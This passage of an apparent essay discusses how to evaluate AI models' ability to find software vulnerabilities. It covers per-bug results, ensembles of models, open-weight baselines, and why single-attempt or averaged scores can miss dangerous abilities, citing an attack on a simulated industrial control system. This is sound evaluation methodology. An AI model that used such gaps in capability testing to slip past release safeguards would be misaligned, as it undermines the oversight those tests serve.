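The results for each bug are the most useful, because readers can calculate much of the rest from them. Twenty models make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and readers can work out which bugs each group finds without running it separately. A system in which models work together on a task, like XBOW's alternating agents, still needs its own test. Publishing the results for each bug needn't expose unfixed flaws, since a table can identify each flaw by a number and a general class.

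Counts of unique finds need the most careful interpretation because they depend on which other models are tested. If two models report 60 and 50 bugs, with 20 in common, the second has 30 unique finds. If a model closely related to the second is then added to the test and finds 28 of those 30, the second has only two unique finds, although its ability hasn't changed. It still contributes just as much to an ensemble that doesn't include the related model.

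Item response theory is still useful for analysing results by bug. Two models will agree on very easy and very hard bugs even if they are otherwise unalike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) uses item response models to estimate how much agreement to expect from difficulty alone, and then looks for agreement beyond that. The same method can identify bugs that a model finds much more often than its overall ability predicts, such as bug 4 for the smaller model. These results depend on which models are compared, so a study should name them.

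### Testing for dangerous abilities

AI companies and governments also test models to decide whether they are too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Suppose a policy requires safeguards for any model that finds at least 80 bugs in a test program. A model that finds 60 bugs and another that finds 50 would both be allowed without them, but if only 20 of those bugs are found by both models, someone who uses both will find 90.

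A more useful test would measure what a new model adds to the models anyone can already get, including open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models had come to match earlier agents at finding and confirming vulnerabilities without human help. A new model with a modest score may add more to these available models than one with a high score.

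Adding up the bugs that different models find can also exaggerate the danger. Attackers have to separate real bugs from false reports, and bugs spread over many programs may be useless to someone attacking one company. An evaluation of combined models should therefore include the work of checking reports and use a realistic target.

A low score is also weak evidence that a model is safe, because an attacker can try many times. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on simulated networks. Mythos Preview completed an attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. If that was its true rate, a test with only one attempt would have missed the ability 70% of the time. Epoch AI notes that every other model failed all ten attempts, but a model with a 26% chance of succeeding on each attempt would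 still do that about one time in 20.

Epoch AI couldn't include Mythos's success in the Cyber ECI because the institute hadn't published the average progress that the index needs. So an index can leave out the result that matters most for safety.

Average recall is also the wrong measure when finding one serious flaw is enough. If a program has 100 serious flaws and a model has an independent 5% chance of finding each, its expected recall is only 5%, but it has a 99% chance of finding at least one. Epoch AI's *FAQ* likewise warns that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. To rule out such a specialised ability, evaluators would need to test a model on many kinds of flaw, with several harnesses and enough attempts to detect a rare success.
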